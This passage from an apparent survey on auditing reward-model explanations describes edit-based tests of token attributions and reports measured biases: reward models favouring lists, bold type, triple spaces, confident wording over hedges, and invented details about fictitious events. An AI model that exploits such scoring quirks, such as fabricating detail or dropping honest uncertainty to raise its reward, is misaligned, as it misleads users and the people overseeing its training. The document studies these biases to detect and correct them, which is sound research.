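An edit's effect can be too small to detect in a single response but clear in the average over many. Suppose rewording moves scores with a standard deviation of 0.4, and removing a hedge raises them by 0.3. In a single response, a change of 0.3 is well within the noise. Over 100 responses, the average difference has a standard error of about $\sqrt{2}\times 0.4/\sqrt{100} = 0.06$, so an effect of 0.3 is easy to detect. That would show that the model penalises hedges in general, but it wouldn't confirm the attribution for a particular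 hedge. To check that attribution, the auditor needs to compare the average scores of several rewrites of the same response with the hedge and several without it.

The paraphrases need to change about as much text as the edit does. Yang and colleagues found that, on one triage question, paraphrases changed a small Llama model's answer 6% of the time when they altered 5% of the tokens, and 14% of the time when they altered 60%. So a full paraphrase would be an unfairly strict control for an edit that removes two words. They ask for paraphrases that match the edit's share of changed tokens to within half a percentage point, with up to 50 attempts.

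A neutral paraphrase must also keep the features under study, and many paraphrases don't. One in *reWordBench* expands the eight-word answer "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins" to 14 words, so it can't serve as a control in a test of length. Paraphrases chosen for their effect are also unsuitable as controls. Those in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* are designed to flip preferences, which makes them good for finding weaknesses, but they would set the threshold far too high.

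Averaging scores over paraphrases has limited benefit. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) studied reward models that combine images and text. It averaged scores over five variants of each instruction and still found that equivalent instructions led to contradictory rankings.

Scoring the same text repeatedly is no substitute for a comparison with paraphrases. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) subtracts the rate at which a judge changes its verdict on an identical input, which makes sense for models that generate answers with some randomness. Yang and colleagues also tried this. The effect exceeded random variation in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, task and model, but 12 of those 14 failed the comparison with paraphrases. A scalar reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time, so almost any change would count as significant in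 a test based on repeated runs.

The threshold can be too strict if some paraphrases change the meaning, because these widen the spread. An edit whose effect doesn't exceed the threshold can't be distinguished from rewording, but the feature may still have an effect. The comparison can still detect some small effects. In a test on 4,472 short biographies, Yang and colleagues found that making the subject female shifted a model's log-odds of "professor" over "nurse" by about half a unit. The shift was consistent enough to detect even though the share of changed answers was only 0.7 points higher than under paraphrasing.

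### Checking the edits

Someone has to confirm that an edit changed the intended feature, kept the meaning and left other features unchanged. Automatic similarity scores catch only obvious failures. For some of its edits, *reWordBench* requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between the sentence embeddings of the original and altered text, yet its examples include "Dolphin and shark" changed to "Dolphin in Shark".

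Small manual checks leave a lot of uncertainty. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) examined 40 paraphrases by hand and found 39 valid, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 13%. The one failure came from a prompt with a unique correct answer, such as the name of a country. The rewriter was told to avoid the original wording as far as possible, which is risky when the right answer is a single word. GPT-5 mini then checked all 400 paraphrases and flagged nine.

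A different check is to ask people which version they prefer. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three judgements on each of 100 pairs per cue, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. They report agreement rates between 71.9% for length and 85.7% for vagueness. The lowest possible rate is 66.7%, and three people choosing at random between two answers would average 75%, or slightly less if some votes are ties, so people hardly agreed about length or flattery (74.1%). Low agreement is not a bad sign for a feature that shouldn't affect quality, because people ought to be split between two equally good answers, but it makes the majority vote on any one pair a poor standard for judging the reward model.

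However, a lack of agreement doesn't prove that two versions are equally good. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) uses a stronger method, an equivalence test, to check whether the difference in human ratings is reliably smaller than a fixed margin of 0.30 points. It adds markers such as an appeal to authority or to popular opinion without changing the body of the answer. The difference in human ratings stayed within the margin for all four kinds of marker, while a language model judge lowered its scores by 0.57 to 1.56 points. An auditor of a reward model could run the same test on hedged and unhedged answers before interpreting any change in reward as a bias.

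Language models can check far more edits than people can, but their ratings have no fixed scale. He and colleagues included random perturbations as deliberately bad edits. For removals, two model judges gave these edits average scores of 1.82 and 4.21 out of 10. A pass mark of 4 would have rejected most of them under the first judge and perhaps accepted many under the second, so auditors should include some bad edits of their own to calibrate the pass mark. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) uses a model judge to screen rewrites and lets a person overrule it after reading its reasons. This is quick, but a reviewer who sees the verdict first may be inclined to accept it.

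Some faulty edits will pass any of these checks. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) allows for this by comparing two large sets of edited papers, one with edits that damage the reasoning and one with edits that don't, on the assumption that leftover errors affect both. The comparison works only if the errors are about equally common in the two sets. Auditors should also reject bad edits before looking at the rewards, or they will be tempted to look harder for faults in edits that gave unexpected results.

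## What edits show about length, hedging and formatting

Researchers have run edits like these on more than a dozen reward models. They did not compute token attributions in the same experiments, but a faithful attribution would have to predict the effects they measured. The results are clear for some cues, but those for length appear to contradict each other because the studies counted different things.

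### Length and the score

Reber and colleagues applied their double rewrites to three released reward models: FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, ArmoRM and OffsetBias, which its developers designed to correct several of FsfairX's biases, including length bias. GPT-4o made forum answers and film reviews longer or shorter. Comparing long responses with short ones gave much larger length effects than the double rewrites did. They conclude that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. OffsetBias's improvement over FsfairX also looks smaller when measured with double rewrites, and OffsetBias may have accidentally learned to penalise complexity during training.

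Their appendix prints the ArmoRM scores of eight randomly chosen forum answers and their rewrites. The scores run from about 0.08 to 0.17, and averaging them shows how much the correction matters:

| Comparison | Average effect of being longer |
|---|---|
| Long originals against short originals | +0.014 |
| Each original against its rewrite | +0.019 |
| Each rewrite against the rewrite of the rewrite | +0.002 |

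The longer version scored higher in all eight cases with single rewrites but in five with double rewrites, where the remaining average effect is smaller than its standard error. Eight answers are too few to establish the size of the effect, but they follow the same pattern as the full results.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also used double rewrites by GPT-4o to test four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same Skywork preference data. To test the effect of length, they used 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbot answers. The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, and people preferred it in 33.7%. These figures seem to leave out ties and split votes, since 33.7% is 30 of the 89 pairs left after removing them.

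A win rate of 60.1% is compatible with a small effect. If the score changes follow a bell curve, the average change is about a quarter of their standard deviation. With 89 pairs, any one model's win rate is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.

Only 10.1 points of the 26.4-point gap between models and people come from the models choosing the longer version more often than chance. The other 16.3 come from people's preference for the shorter version, so a reward model that ignored length completely would still differ from people by 16.3 points. Someone deciding whether the model is a good grader needs to know the whole gap, but an attribution is a claim about the score, so the auditor should check it against the effect on the score alone.

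Bharadwaj and colleagues also report miscalibration, the share of pairs on which a model and the majority of raters disagree. After they retrained the models on pairs in which a padded answer loses, the longer version's win rate fell by 15.2 points, but miscalibration fell by only 3.4. If the models' choices had been unrelated to people's, the lower win rate alone would have cut miscalibration by about 5 points. So there is no sign that the models got better at recognising when people prefer the longer version.

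### When a longer answer scores lower

Newer reward models can penalise length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested three models from Skywork's V2 series, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older one based on DeBERTa, using GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. For each problem, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct supplied a correct solution and a wrong one, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. It then expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. A good reward model should prefer both correct versions to the wrong solution.

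| Reward model | Concise correct solution beats wrong one | Verbose correct solution beats wrong one | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

DeBERTa could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, but it strongly favoured long solutions. The other four models did worse with verbose solutions. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, because the models' developers curated the training data to remove a preference for length.

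The gap may also come from the rewriter. An 8-billion-parameter model that adds 300 words of explanation may also add mistakes or unclear writing, which a grader should mark down, and the experiment has no second rewrite to cancel such changes. Fein and colleagues largely closed the gap in most of the models by removing a single direction from the hidden state, the one that separates verbose solutions from concise ones. This doesn't rule out the rewriter as the cause, because the direction captures anything that consistently differs between the two, including mistakes.

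On RewardBench 2, a general benchmark, two of the models that penalised verbose maths still tended to give longer responses higher rewards. The rank correlation between length and reward was 0.27 for the Llama-based Skywork model and 0.37 for the Allen Institute's. An auditor who looked only at these correlations would wrongly predict that making a maths response more verbose raises its reward. The difference may come from the confounding that Reber and colleagues describe, or from the change in subject matter.

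Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, report what looks like a much larger effect. They used GPT-4o-mini to lengthen or shorten responses, for instance by adding or removing filler, and a classifier to check that the meaning was preserved. They counted a pair as length-biased if more than half of these edits flipped the preference, which was true of 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47.4%).

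This doesn't mean that length decides half of a typical reward model's preferences. Kim and colleagues selected only pairs in which the preferred response was longer, and they didn't use neutral paraphrases to measure how many flips rewording alone would cause. They scored the pairs with OpenLLaMA-3B, a small and fairly old model. A reward model built on it averaged 48.6% on the original RewardBench, where guessing gives 50%. If a model can hardly tell good answers from bad, its preferences may flip after almost any edit.

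That related reward model does have a strong length bias, though. On Chatbot Arena pairs in which people preferred a clearly shorter answer, it scored that answer higher only 24.9% of the time. Retraining all its weights on the edited pairs weakened the bias, raising this figure to 49.3%, but the model's RewardBench average was still only 50.6%, little better than chance.

The four studies disagree less than their headline figures suggest, partly because they measured different things. Reber and colleagues measured the average change in score, Bharadwaj and colleagues a win rate and its distance from human preference, Fein and colleagues a change in accuracy, and Kim and colleagues the share of flips in a selected sample. They also lengthened the text in different ways, from adding filler to adding steps of reasoning. But the effect of length does differ in sign between models, as it did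 between DeBERTa and the newer models on identical solutions. An attribution therefore isn't wrong just because it finds that a model doesn't reward length, or penalizes it.

### Hedges and stated confidence

Most of the evidence on hedging suggests a bias against it. Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues reported in 2024 that people who label preference data are biased against texts that express uncertainty. Jixuan Leng and colleagues then attached confidence ratings from 0 to 10 to responses and found that reward models favoured high stated confidence whether or not the response was good.

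Fein and colleagues tested a verbal hedge on more than 27,000 questions from four collections, covering general knowledge, academic subjects, reasoning and maths. They compared "The answer is …" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is …", using a fixed template to avoid the accidental changes a rewriter can make. They tested right and wrong answers separately. The first two result columns below give the range over the four collections, and the last gives the average.

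| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats the same answer stated directly | Direct correct answer beats the same answer hedged | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 27–39% | 64–79% | 9.4 points |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 2–10% | 98–100% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 3–24% | 91–100% | 23.1 points |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 1–10% | 93–100% | 27.1 points |
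| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 6–63% | 85–100% | 22.6 points |

The middle column covers only questions where the reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one when neither was hedged. In nearly every setting, the hedge lowered the score of most answers, right or wrong, so the models were mainly rewarding tone. Averaged over the collections, three of the five models scored a directly stated wrong answer above a hedged correct one more than half the time.

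The one exception is PlausibleQA, a set of questions with believable wrong options, where the Allen Institute's model preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer 62.6% of the time. When the model had ranked the answers incorrectly, it also preferred the hedged version of the correct answer in about three cases out of four. A reward model can therefore penalise hedging on one kind of question and reward it on another.

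The experiment tested only one hedge, in one-sentence answers. The hedge also added seven words, and the experiment had no neutral opening of the same length for comparison. A "probably" in the middle of a 300-word answer might matter much less. For an attribution test, the result supports expecting a negative value for a similar hedge in a short answer, but it doesn't show how large that value should be in reward points.

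Fein and colleagues also labeled correct answers "confidence: low", "medium" or "high". A well-calibrated reward model would prefer the higher labels on questions where it ranks the correct answer first. The correlation between the preferred label and a correct ranking was only 0.35 in the best model and almost zero in DeBERTa.

Hedges that give a number may affect scores differently. Starting from 50 response pairs, He and colleagues used their explanation method to look for unwanted preferences in RM-Mistral-7B. One of the six behaviours it identified was quantified uncertainty. Stating a probability might therefore raise a score where "I'm not entirely sure" would lower it, although nobody has compared the two on the same model.

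These preferences can be at least partly corrected. *BiasReducer* (2026) adjusts only a reward model's final linear layer to make it less sensitive to attributes such as length and confidence. This improved results on three benchmarks by an average of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points across five reward models.

### Lists and bold type

Structure had the strongest effect and the least miscalibration of the five cues that Bharadwaj and colleagues studied. The reward models chose the more structured version, typically a list, in 89.5% of pairs, and people did so at about the same rate. The paper reports miscalibration of about 15% in its main results and 12.6% in its section on retraining.

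Either figure is less impressive than it sounds. If the models and the raters had each picked the structured version 89.5% of the time, independently of each other, they would have disagreed on only 19% of pairs. Miscalibration is low mostly because both usually pick lists, so it is little evidence of whether the models can identify the few answers that read better as prose.

The win rate doesn't measure the size of the bonus either. If two versions differ only in formatting, a reward model that adds 0.01 points for a list will prefer the list every time. Bharadwaj and colleagues compare the models' preferences with the training data, where raters chose the structured response in 65.5% of pairs in which only one response had structure. They take the difference as a sign that the models exaggerate the cue. But training pairs also differ in content, which often outweighs the formatting. Edited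 pairs differ in little besides formatting, so the win rate should be higher even if the model has learned a bonus of the right size.

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) instead measured average score differences on the 8-billion-parameter, Llama-based Skywork-V2 model. Three language models from different companies made the edits, with instructions to leave all other formatting alone. On 512 prompts from a broad mixture, bold type was the only one of seven formatting features that the reward model favoured. On 64 requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists.

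So the same list can raise a recipe's score but not an essay's. The difference from the 89.5% reported by Bharadwaj and colleagues could come from the newer model, the prompts, the narrower edits or the possible mix-up in the older study's rewriting instructions. An audit of list markers should report results by prompt type, since an average over all prompts could hide the effect.

### Jargon and vagueness

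Jargon and vagueness had the highest miscalibration, over 50% each, but the reward models treated them differently. They chose the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, showing almost no preference on average, while people chose it in only 20.9%. The whole gap comes from people's dislike of technical language, which the models' choices didn't reflect. At these rates, unrelated choices would disagree on 48.5% of pairs, so the models' choices gave almost no information about people's.

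These edits don't show a large positive effect from technical terms, so the high miscalibration is not a good reason to expect a large positive attribution on them. Single terms could still matter, since a near-even win rate can hide gains in some answers and losses in others.

The models preferred the worse, vaguer version in about 61% of pairs. The 100 questions were about research on language processing and needed expertise, so three of the paper's authors acted as the raters. However, the edit changes much more than tone. GPT-4o had to touch on many aspects without detail in the vague version and go deeper into the most relevant aspect in the specific one, so the two versions contain different facts.

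The vague and specific answers may also differ in formatting. In the one example the paper prints at length, the vague answer is a series of labelled points, such as "Data Utilization", while the specific answer is ordinary prose. Some of the preference for vagueness could therefore be a preference for structure. Vagueness is also not confined to a single span, so a heat map could at best mark the broad phrases that replace details.

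### Searching for cues that nobody listed

Most of these studies began with a list of suspects. Wang and colleagues built a search that proposes its own. For a feature $A$, they define the reward model's bias strength as

$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{i}\big[r(x, y^i_{A=1}) - r(x, y^i_{A=0})\big]$$

where $x$ is a prompt and $y^i_{A=1}$ and $y^i_{A=0}$ are versions of the $i$-th response with and without the feature. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also judges each pair, and $J(A)$ is the share in which it prefers the version with the feature, counting ties as half. The feature is a bias if $R(A) > 0$ and $J(A) < 0.5$. The definition thus keeps apart the effect on the score and the departure from good judgement, which the length studies tend to mix, although a model takes the place of human raters.

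In the first step of the search, a language model receives several responses to a prompt and their scores, then suggests features that distinguish the high-scoring ones. Other models edit those features into responses. The search keeps the candidates with high $R$ and low $J$, generates variations on them, and repeats. Across 20 topics it produced 17 final candidates, 10 of which passed significance tests for both $R$ and $J$ on new prompts.

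The oddest finding was that the reward model favored triple spaces between words on many conversational topics, though not all. The search that led to this finding began with a typo in one sampled response, which prompted tests of spelling errors. In small batches, spelling errors lowered the score by 0.40 points on average and repeated words lowered it by 0.76, but extra spacing raised it by 0.91 and triple spaces raised it by 0.41. The judge preferred the triple-spaced version only 3% of the time.

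On questions about events that never happened, adding specific invented details to an answer raised its reward score by 2.52 points, but the judge preferred the invented version in only 15.6% of pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 2.52-point bonus raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 93%.

Triple spaces would make an unusually good test for an attribution method because they don't change the meaning, their positions are known, and the auditor can measure their total effect on any response. A faithful attribution of the triple-spaced version should give the extra spaces positive values wherever removing them lowers the score. The invented details are less suitable because removing them changes what the answer claims.

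Wang and colleagues compare each edited response with the original, not with a second rewrite, so any tidying by the editing model counts towards $R(A)$. Most of the originals came from small models, whose writing might benefit from tidying. Wang and colleagues told the editing models not to correct anything and found that three different editors gave similar results. These steps help but can't rule out habits that all three editors share.

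The search can also miss cues. Wang and colleagues added artificial bonuses for features such as section headings and tested whether the first step would suggest those features. This step worked best when a fair share of the sampled responses had the feature and a fair share did not. A cue that never appears in the samples can be found only through later variations, as the triple spaces were.

### Scoring one token at a time

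A reward model can also score single words without editing. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* tests ten models, scoring every token in each model's vocabulary as a complete response to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma 2. In a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, "LOVE" scored 4.56, "wonder" 4.09 and "murdering" −9.44. Rankings differed markedly between models, even those from the same developer, and common tokens tended to score too high.

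The scan measures $r(x, w)$, the score of the word $w$ as the whole response, so it doesn't measure what $w$ contributes to a longer answer $y$. That contribution is the difference between the scores of $y$ with and without $w$, and it depends on the other words in $y$. For example, "wonder" is a fine reply to the question above, but a hedge in "I wonder whether it's Canberra".

A single-token score measured from an empty response gives a token's contribution when it is added first. That contribution has a weight of $1/n$ in the token's Shapley value for an answer of $n$ tokens, or 0.5% for a 200-token answer. The scores also depend on the prompt. The models were more sensitive to differences among positive words, but a negatively worded question reversed this pattern. A vocabulary scan can suggest words worth editing, but testing whether they matter in an actual answer still requires an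 edit.

### Measured effects by cue

In the table below, a win rate is the share of edited pairs in which the version with more of the cue scored higher.

| Cue | Direction | Size | Agreement across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, general answers | Slightly up on average | Win rate of 60.1%; much smaller effects with double rewrites than in naive comparisons | Average of four models for the win rate; naive comparisons overstated the effect in three others |
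| Length, maths solutions | Up or down | Accuracy up 34.2 points in one model, down 7.5 to 25.0 in the others | Four newer models against one older one |
| Verbal hedge in a short answer | Down | 9.4 to 30.6 points of accuracy | All five on average, with an exception on one set of questions |
| Lists and structure | Up, depending on the prompt | Win rate of 89.5% | Average of four models; a newer model favoured lists only for how-to requests |
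| Bold type | Up | Positive average change in score | One model, on both sets of prompts |
| Jargon | Almost none on average | Win rate of 47.5% | Average of four models |
| Vagueness | Up, possibly helped by formatting | Win rate of about 61% | Average of four models |
| Invented details about fictitious events | Up | 2.52 points | One model |
| Triple spaces | Up on many conversational topics | 0.41 points in a small batch | One model |

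## How often explanations survive an edit

An auditor can check an attribution against measured effects like these. The auditor computes the attribution first, uses it to write down a prediction for each edit, and then compares the predictions with the changes in score.

### Scoring a heat map

For a span $S$, the prediction is the sum of its tokens' attributions:

$$\hat d_S = \sum_{i \in S} a_i$$

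A positive value means that the score should drop by that much when an edit removes the feature. To measure the actual drop, the auditor needs $K$ rewrites without the feature, $y'_1, \dots, y'_K$, and $K$ neutral paraphrases that keep it, $y''_1, \dots, y''_K$. The observed drop is the difference between their average scores:

$$d_S = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r(x, y''_k) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r(x, y'_k)$$

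The auditor then needs two cut-offs, both fixed in advance. A span counts as flagged if $|\hat d_S|$ is above the first. An edit counts as moving the score if $|d_S|$ is above the second, which depends on how much neutral paraphrases move the score. This gives four outcomes:

| | The edit moves the score | The edit doesn't move the score |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Confirmed | False alarm |
| Not flagged | Miss | Correctly unflagged |

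When editing a flagged span moves the score in the wrong direction, the error should be counted separately from false alarms. It is worse than a false alarm because a developer who trusted the attribution would correct the reward model the wrong way.

All the numbers in this example are invented, and both cut-offs are 0.3. The response has a bullet list, a hedge, some bold type and a 40-token passage that repeats an earlier point. Cutting the passage tests the effect of length.

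| Edit | Predicted drop | Observed drop | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the bullet list into prose | +0.80 | +0.90 | Confirmed |
| Remove "I think" | −0.50 | −0.10 | False alarm |
| Cut the repeated passage | +0.05 | +0.60 | Miss |
| Remove the bold type | +0.10 | +0.05 | Correctly unflagged |

The attribution is wrong about the hedge and misses the length effect, even though the predicted and observed signs agree for all four edits and the rank correlation is 0.8. Sign agreement is misleading here because two of the observed drops are too small to distinguish from the effect of rewording, so it is better to count signs only for edits that change the score by more than rewording does. The rank correlation is high because the two orderings differ only in swapping the repeated passage and the bold type, and it ignores the size of the predictions.

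The length result depends on whether the auditor flags single tokens or whole spans, because length is not a property of any one token. If each of the 40 tokens had an attribution of 0.015, no token would stand out on a heat map, but their sum would equal the drop of 0.6. The auditor should therefore apply the cut-off to whole spans.

With many responses, the auditor can calculate a hit rate for each cue, such as the share of flagged hedges whose removal moves the score as predicted. The auditor also needs to compare these rates with those for unflagged spans, because the flags carry no information if edits to unflagged hedges move the score just as often.

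### No published hit rates for token attributions

No published study appears to have edited the tokens that gradients or Shapley values flag in a reward model and reported how often the attributions were correct for each cue. Wu et al. and Koo et al. judge their attributions mainly by how well the models they train perform.

The computation needed for scoring can't explain the gap. Koo and colleagues count 40,000 operations to compute their Shapley scores for a 200-token response. Testing ten spans with five rewrites each, plus 20 neutral paraphrases, takes 70 scores. Writing and checking the edits takes more work, but suitable pairs already exist. An auditor could run several attribution methods on the hedged answers from Fein and colleagues and compare the signs of the attributions with the measured effects.

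The closest experiments test other kinds of explanation: words chosen by a language model, behaviours described in sentences, and internal parts of the reward model.

### Words chosen by a language model

Jiang and colleagues explain why a reward model prefers one response to another by rewriting both responses in 15 ways. Each rewrite targets one attribute from a fixed list that includes assertiveness, verbosity, clarity and correctness. GPT-4o receives the prompt, both responses and their scores, and lists the words that relate to each attribute. It then uses those words to rewrite each response, making the higher-scored one worse on that attribute or the lower-scored one better. If rewriting for an attribute flips the preference, they count that attribute as highly relevant.

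The words come from GPT-4o's reading of the text, not from the reward model, so the method doesn't test token attributions. GPT-4o is also prompted to change the text's meaning, so a flip may just mean that the reward model is grading well.

The experiments used three small reward models from the OpenAssistant project and 150 response pairs from each of three datasets. Two of the datasets contain short dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, and the third, HelpSteer2, has much longer responses. The table shows how often at least one of the method's 15 rewrites flipped the preference, and how often at least one of 15 random rewrites by GPT-4o did.

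| Dataset | Higher-scored response: attribute rewrites | Higher-scored response: random rewrites | Lower-scored response: attribute rewrites | Lower-scored response: random rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 76% | 64% | 85% | 38% |
| Helpfulness | 81% | 84% | 98% | 23% |
| HelpSteer2 | 83% | 86% | 39% | 5% |

On two of the datasets, random rewrites of the higher-scored response flipped the preference slightly more often than attribute rewrites did. Almost any damage can make a good answer lose, so these flips are weak evidence of which attribute mattered. Attribute rewrites of the lower-scored response flipped the preference much more often than random ones, but GPT-4o's attribute rewrites were meant to improve that response and the random rewrites were not. A fairer control would be to request an improvement without naming an attribute.

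An ablation tests whether the chosen words matter by comparing the standard instruction, which centres the changes on those words, with a stricter one and with one that doesn't mention them. Each cell gives results for harmlessness, helpfulness and HelpSteer2, in that order. The first two columns count pairs in which both responses had at least one such rewrite.

| Instruction | Rewrites that flip the preference | Rewrites that don't | Word-level edit distance |
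|---|---|---|---|
| Change text only at the chosen words | 49%, 72%, 28% | 86%, 79%, 76% | 0.48, 0.47, 0.29 |
| Centre changes on the chosen words | 68%, 80%, 33% | 90%, 74%, 84% | 0.65, 0.61, 0.31 |
| No mention of the words | 64%, 80%, 39% | 55%, 13%, 71% | 0.81, 0.75, 0.50 |

When the edits were no longer centred on words chosen by GPT-4o, the method found flips about as often, but the edits were much larger. On the helpfulness data, flips also became almost unavoidable. In 87% of pairs, all 15 rewrites of at least one response flipped the preference, and if every attribute causes a flip, the flips can't show which one matters. Focusing on the words therefore makes the explanations more specific, but the experiment doesn't establish that GPT-4o chose the right words, because it has no control that centres the edits on randomly chosen words. Smaller edits might work just as well anywhere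 in the response.

Some evidence suggests that flip rates reflect real differences between reward models. Of the three models, only the second DeBERTa model was trained on harmlessness data. When GPT-4o made the higher-scored responses in that dataset worse, this model's preferences flipped most often for attributes such as harmlessness, sensitivity and avoiding an answer. The other two models' attribute rankings had a rank correlation of 0.68 with each other, but only 0.16 and 0.10 with this model's ranking.

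The attributes that make a good response lose often differ from those that make a bad response win. For the first DeBERTa model, the correlation between the two attribute rankings was at most 0.18 on any dataset. An auditor who only removes flagged features can't assume that adding them elsewhere would have the opposite effect.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the method groups together all rewrites that don't flip the preference. It therefore doesn't separate small effects in the intended direction from effects in the opposite direction, such as when a rewrite meant to make a good response worse raises its score.

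One follow-up test comes close to measuring a hit rate for a single phrase. In a conversation about betting on dog fights, adding the words "the hell" to a reply raised its score from the second DeBERTa model and from OffsetBias, a larger reward model. Jiang and colleagues then collected 110 replies along the lines of "What do you mean?" with the same insertion, and counted how often each reward model preferred the rude version:

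| Reward model | Rude version preferred |
|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4B | 75% |
| DeBERTa, first version | 51% |
| DeBERTa, second version | 56% |
| OffsetBias, 8B | 30% |
| Skywork, 8B | 15% |

For OffsetBias, the original observation was correct for that reply but unrepresentative, since it preferred the polite version 70% of the time.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, reused the attribute rewrites for a stricter test, looking for good responses that remain good but score below a bad one, and bad responses that remain bad but score above a good one. On reward models trained for safety, they found such bad responses but largely failed to find such good ones. This failure is unsurprising, since the rewriter is instructed to make a good response worse. It also suggests that many of the flips from rewriting higher-scored responses reflect a real loss of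 quality.

Their own method writes a new response token by token, choosing likely tokens that the reward model scores low. It finds such failures more often, but it can't test an attribution because it doesn't edit the flagged span.

### Behaviours described in sentences

In *RewardExplainer*, He and colleagues train a language model to read two responses and describe behaviours that might explain why one scored higher, such as "Uses bullet points or labels for clarity." GPT-5-mini then adds each behaviour to the lower-scored response and removes it from the higher-scored one.

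The explainer first learns to imitate explanations by GPT-4o. It then learns to prefer explanations for which both edits changed the score as predicted. The test uses 300 new response pairs, with three explanations for each. The trained explainer in the table is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The contrastive explanations use the fixed attributes from Jiang and colleagues.

| Reward model | Explanations | Adding works | Removing works | Both work | Preference predicted |
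|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | Contrastive | 27% | 28% | 21% | 74% |
| | GPT-4o | 46% | 44% | 36% | 75% |
| | Trained explainer | 65% | 59% | 48% | 92% |
| Skywork-V2, 1.7B | Contrastive | 30% | 28% | 23% | 72% |
| | GPT-4o | 50% | 44% | 35% | 79% |
| | Trained explainer | 59% | 52% | 41% | 86% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Contrastive | 25% | 26% | 19% | 74% |
| | GPT-4o | 49% | 47% | 38% | 77% |
| | Trained explainer | 56% | 53% | 43% | 87% |

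On FsfairX, the contrastive and GPT-4o explanations predicted the reward model's preference almost equally well, but GPT-4o's passed both edits much more often. To test prediction, a language model judge reads the explanation and picks the response that shows the behaviour more strongly. The explanation is correct if the reward model scored that response higher. Because this test involves no edits, an explanation can pass by describing any real difference between the responses, even one that doesn't affect the reward model's score. The test is therefore close to a measure of plausibility, which explains how 74% of the contrastive explanations could predict the preference when only 21% passed both edits.

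The 21% shows how rarely GPT-4o's choices survive a test when it picks three attributes from the list after reading each pair. It isn't a fair measure of the original contrastive method, which edits the responses before it reports which attributes mattered.

An edit succeeds if adding the behaviour raises the score, or removing it lowers the score, by any amount. In the invented example above, every prediction would pass, including the one about the hedge. If edits moved scores at random, each edit would succeed half the time, and both the addition and the removal would succeed a quarter of the time.

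A selection effect also makes edits more likely to count as successes. One response in each pair scores higher partly because of accidents of wording, and rewording it replaces some of those accidents with more ordinary ones. Any edit will therefore tend to lower the higher score and raise the lower one, and both changes count as successes. He and colleagues don't report how many of their random edits passed both reward tests, which would have been a useful baseline.

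Adding an attribute worked only 27% of the time on FsfairX, which seems low for such an easy threshold. This is probably because many explanations never led to an edit. Before rewriting, a language model checks that the behaviour is clearly present in the higher-scored response and absent or much weaker in the other. The pipeline discards explanations that fail this check, and the rewriter can also decline to make an edit. These cases probably count as failures, since many of the reported percentages match counts out of all 900 explanations (for example, 65.33% is 588 of 900).

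If so, the results allow a rough estimate of how many explanations led to edits. Let $v$ be that share, and let $p$ and $q$ be the chances that adding and removing work once an edit exists. If the two edits succeed independently, the rates in the table are $vp$, $vq$ and $vpq$, so

$$v = \frac{(vp)(vq)}{vpq}$$

On FsfairX, this gives $v \approx 37\%$ for the contrastive explanations, 56% for GPT-4o and 79% for the trained explainer. Among explanations that led to edits, each edit would then work 74% to 83% of the time, with little difference between the methods. Success in one direction probably makes success in the other more likely, and accounting for this would raise the estimates of $v$ and lower the success rates. Still, much of the benefit of training may come from explanations that describe a clear, editable difference, rather than from identifying more accurately what the reward model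 responds to.

The second training stage helped. On FsfairX, the share of explanations that passed both edits rose from 32% after imitation to 48%. On RM-Mistral-7B, the trained explainer averaged 43.8% over three training runs, about 6 points more than GPT-4o, and the gap was statistically significant in each run. But training rewarded explanations for passing almost the same test used here, with a different GPT-5 model as the rewriter, so some of the improvement could come from explanations that lead to larger edits or to edits that affect general quality.

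An edit can easily change more than the attribute it is meant to test. In one example, the prompt asks why cattle can fly, and the proposed explanation is that the reward model prefers responses that answer directly before giving context. The lower-scored response says in a muddled way that cattle have wings or the ability to fly but can't do so naturally. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly." raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03. The edit puts the answer first, but it also makes the answer clearer and more accurate. In another example, the rewriter added a request to clarify which type of wave the user meant, but also removed an irrelevant question about waves on the moon. The score rose by 2.47 points. Removing a similar request from the other response lowered its score by only 0.31, which might be no more than a neutral paraphrase would change it.

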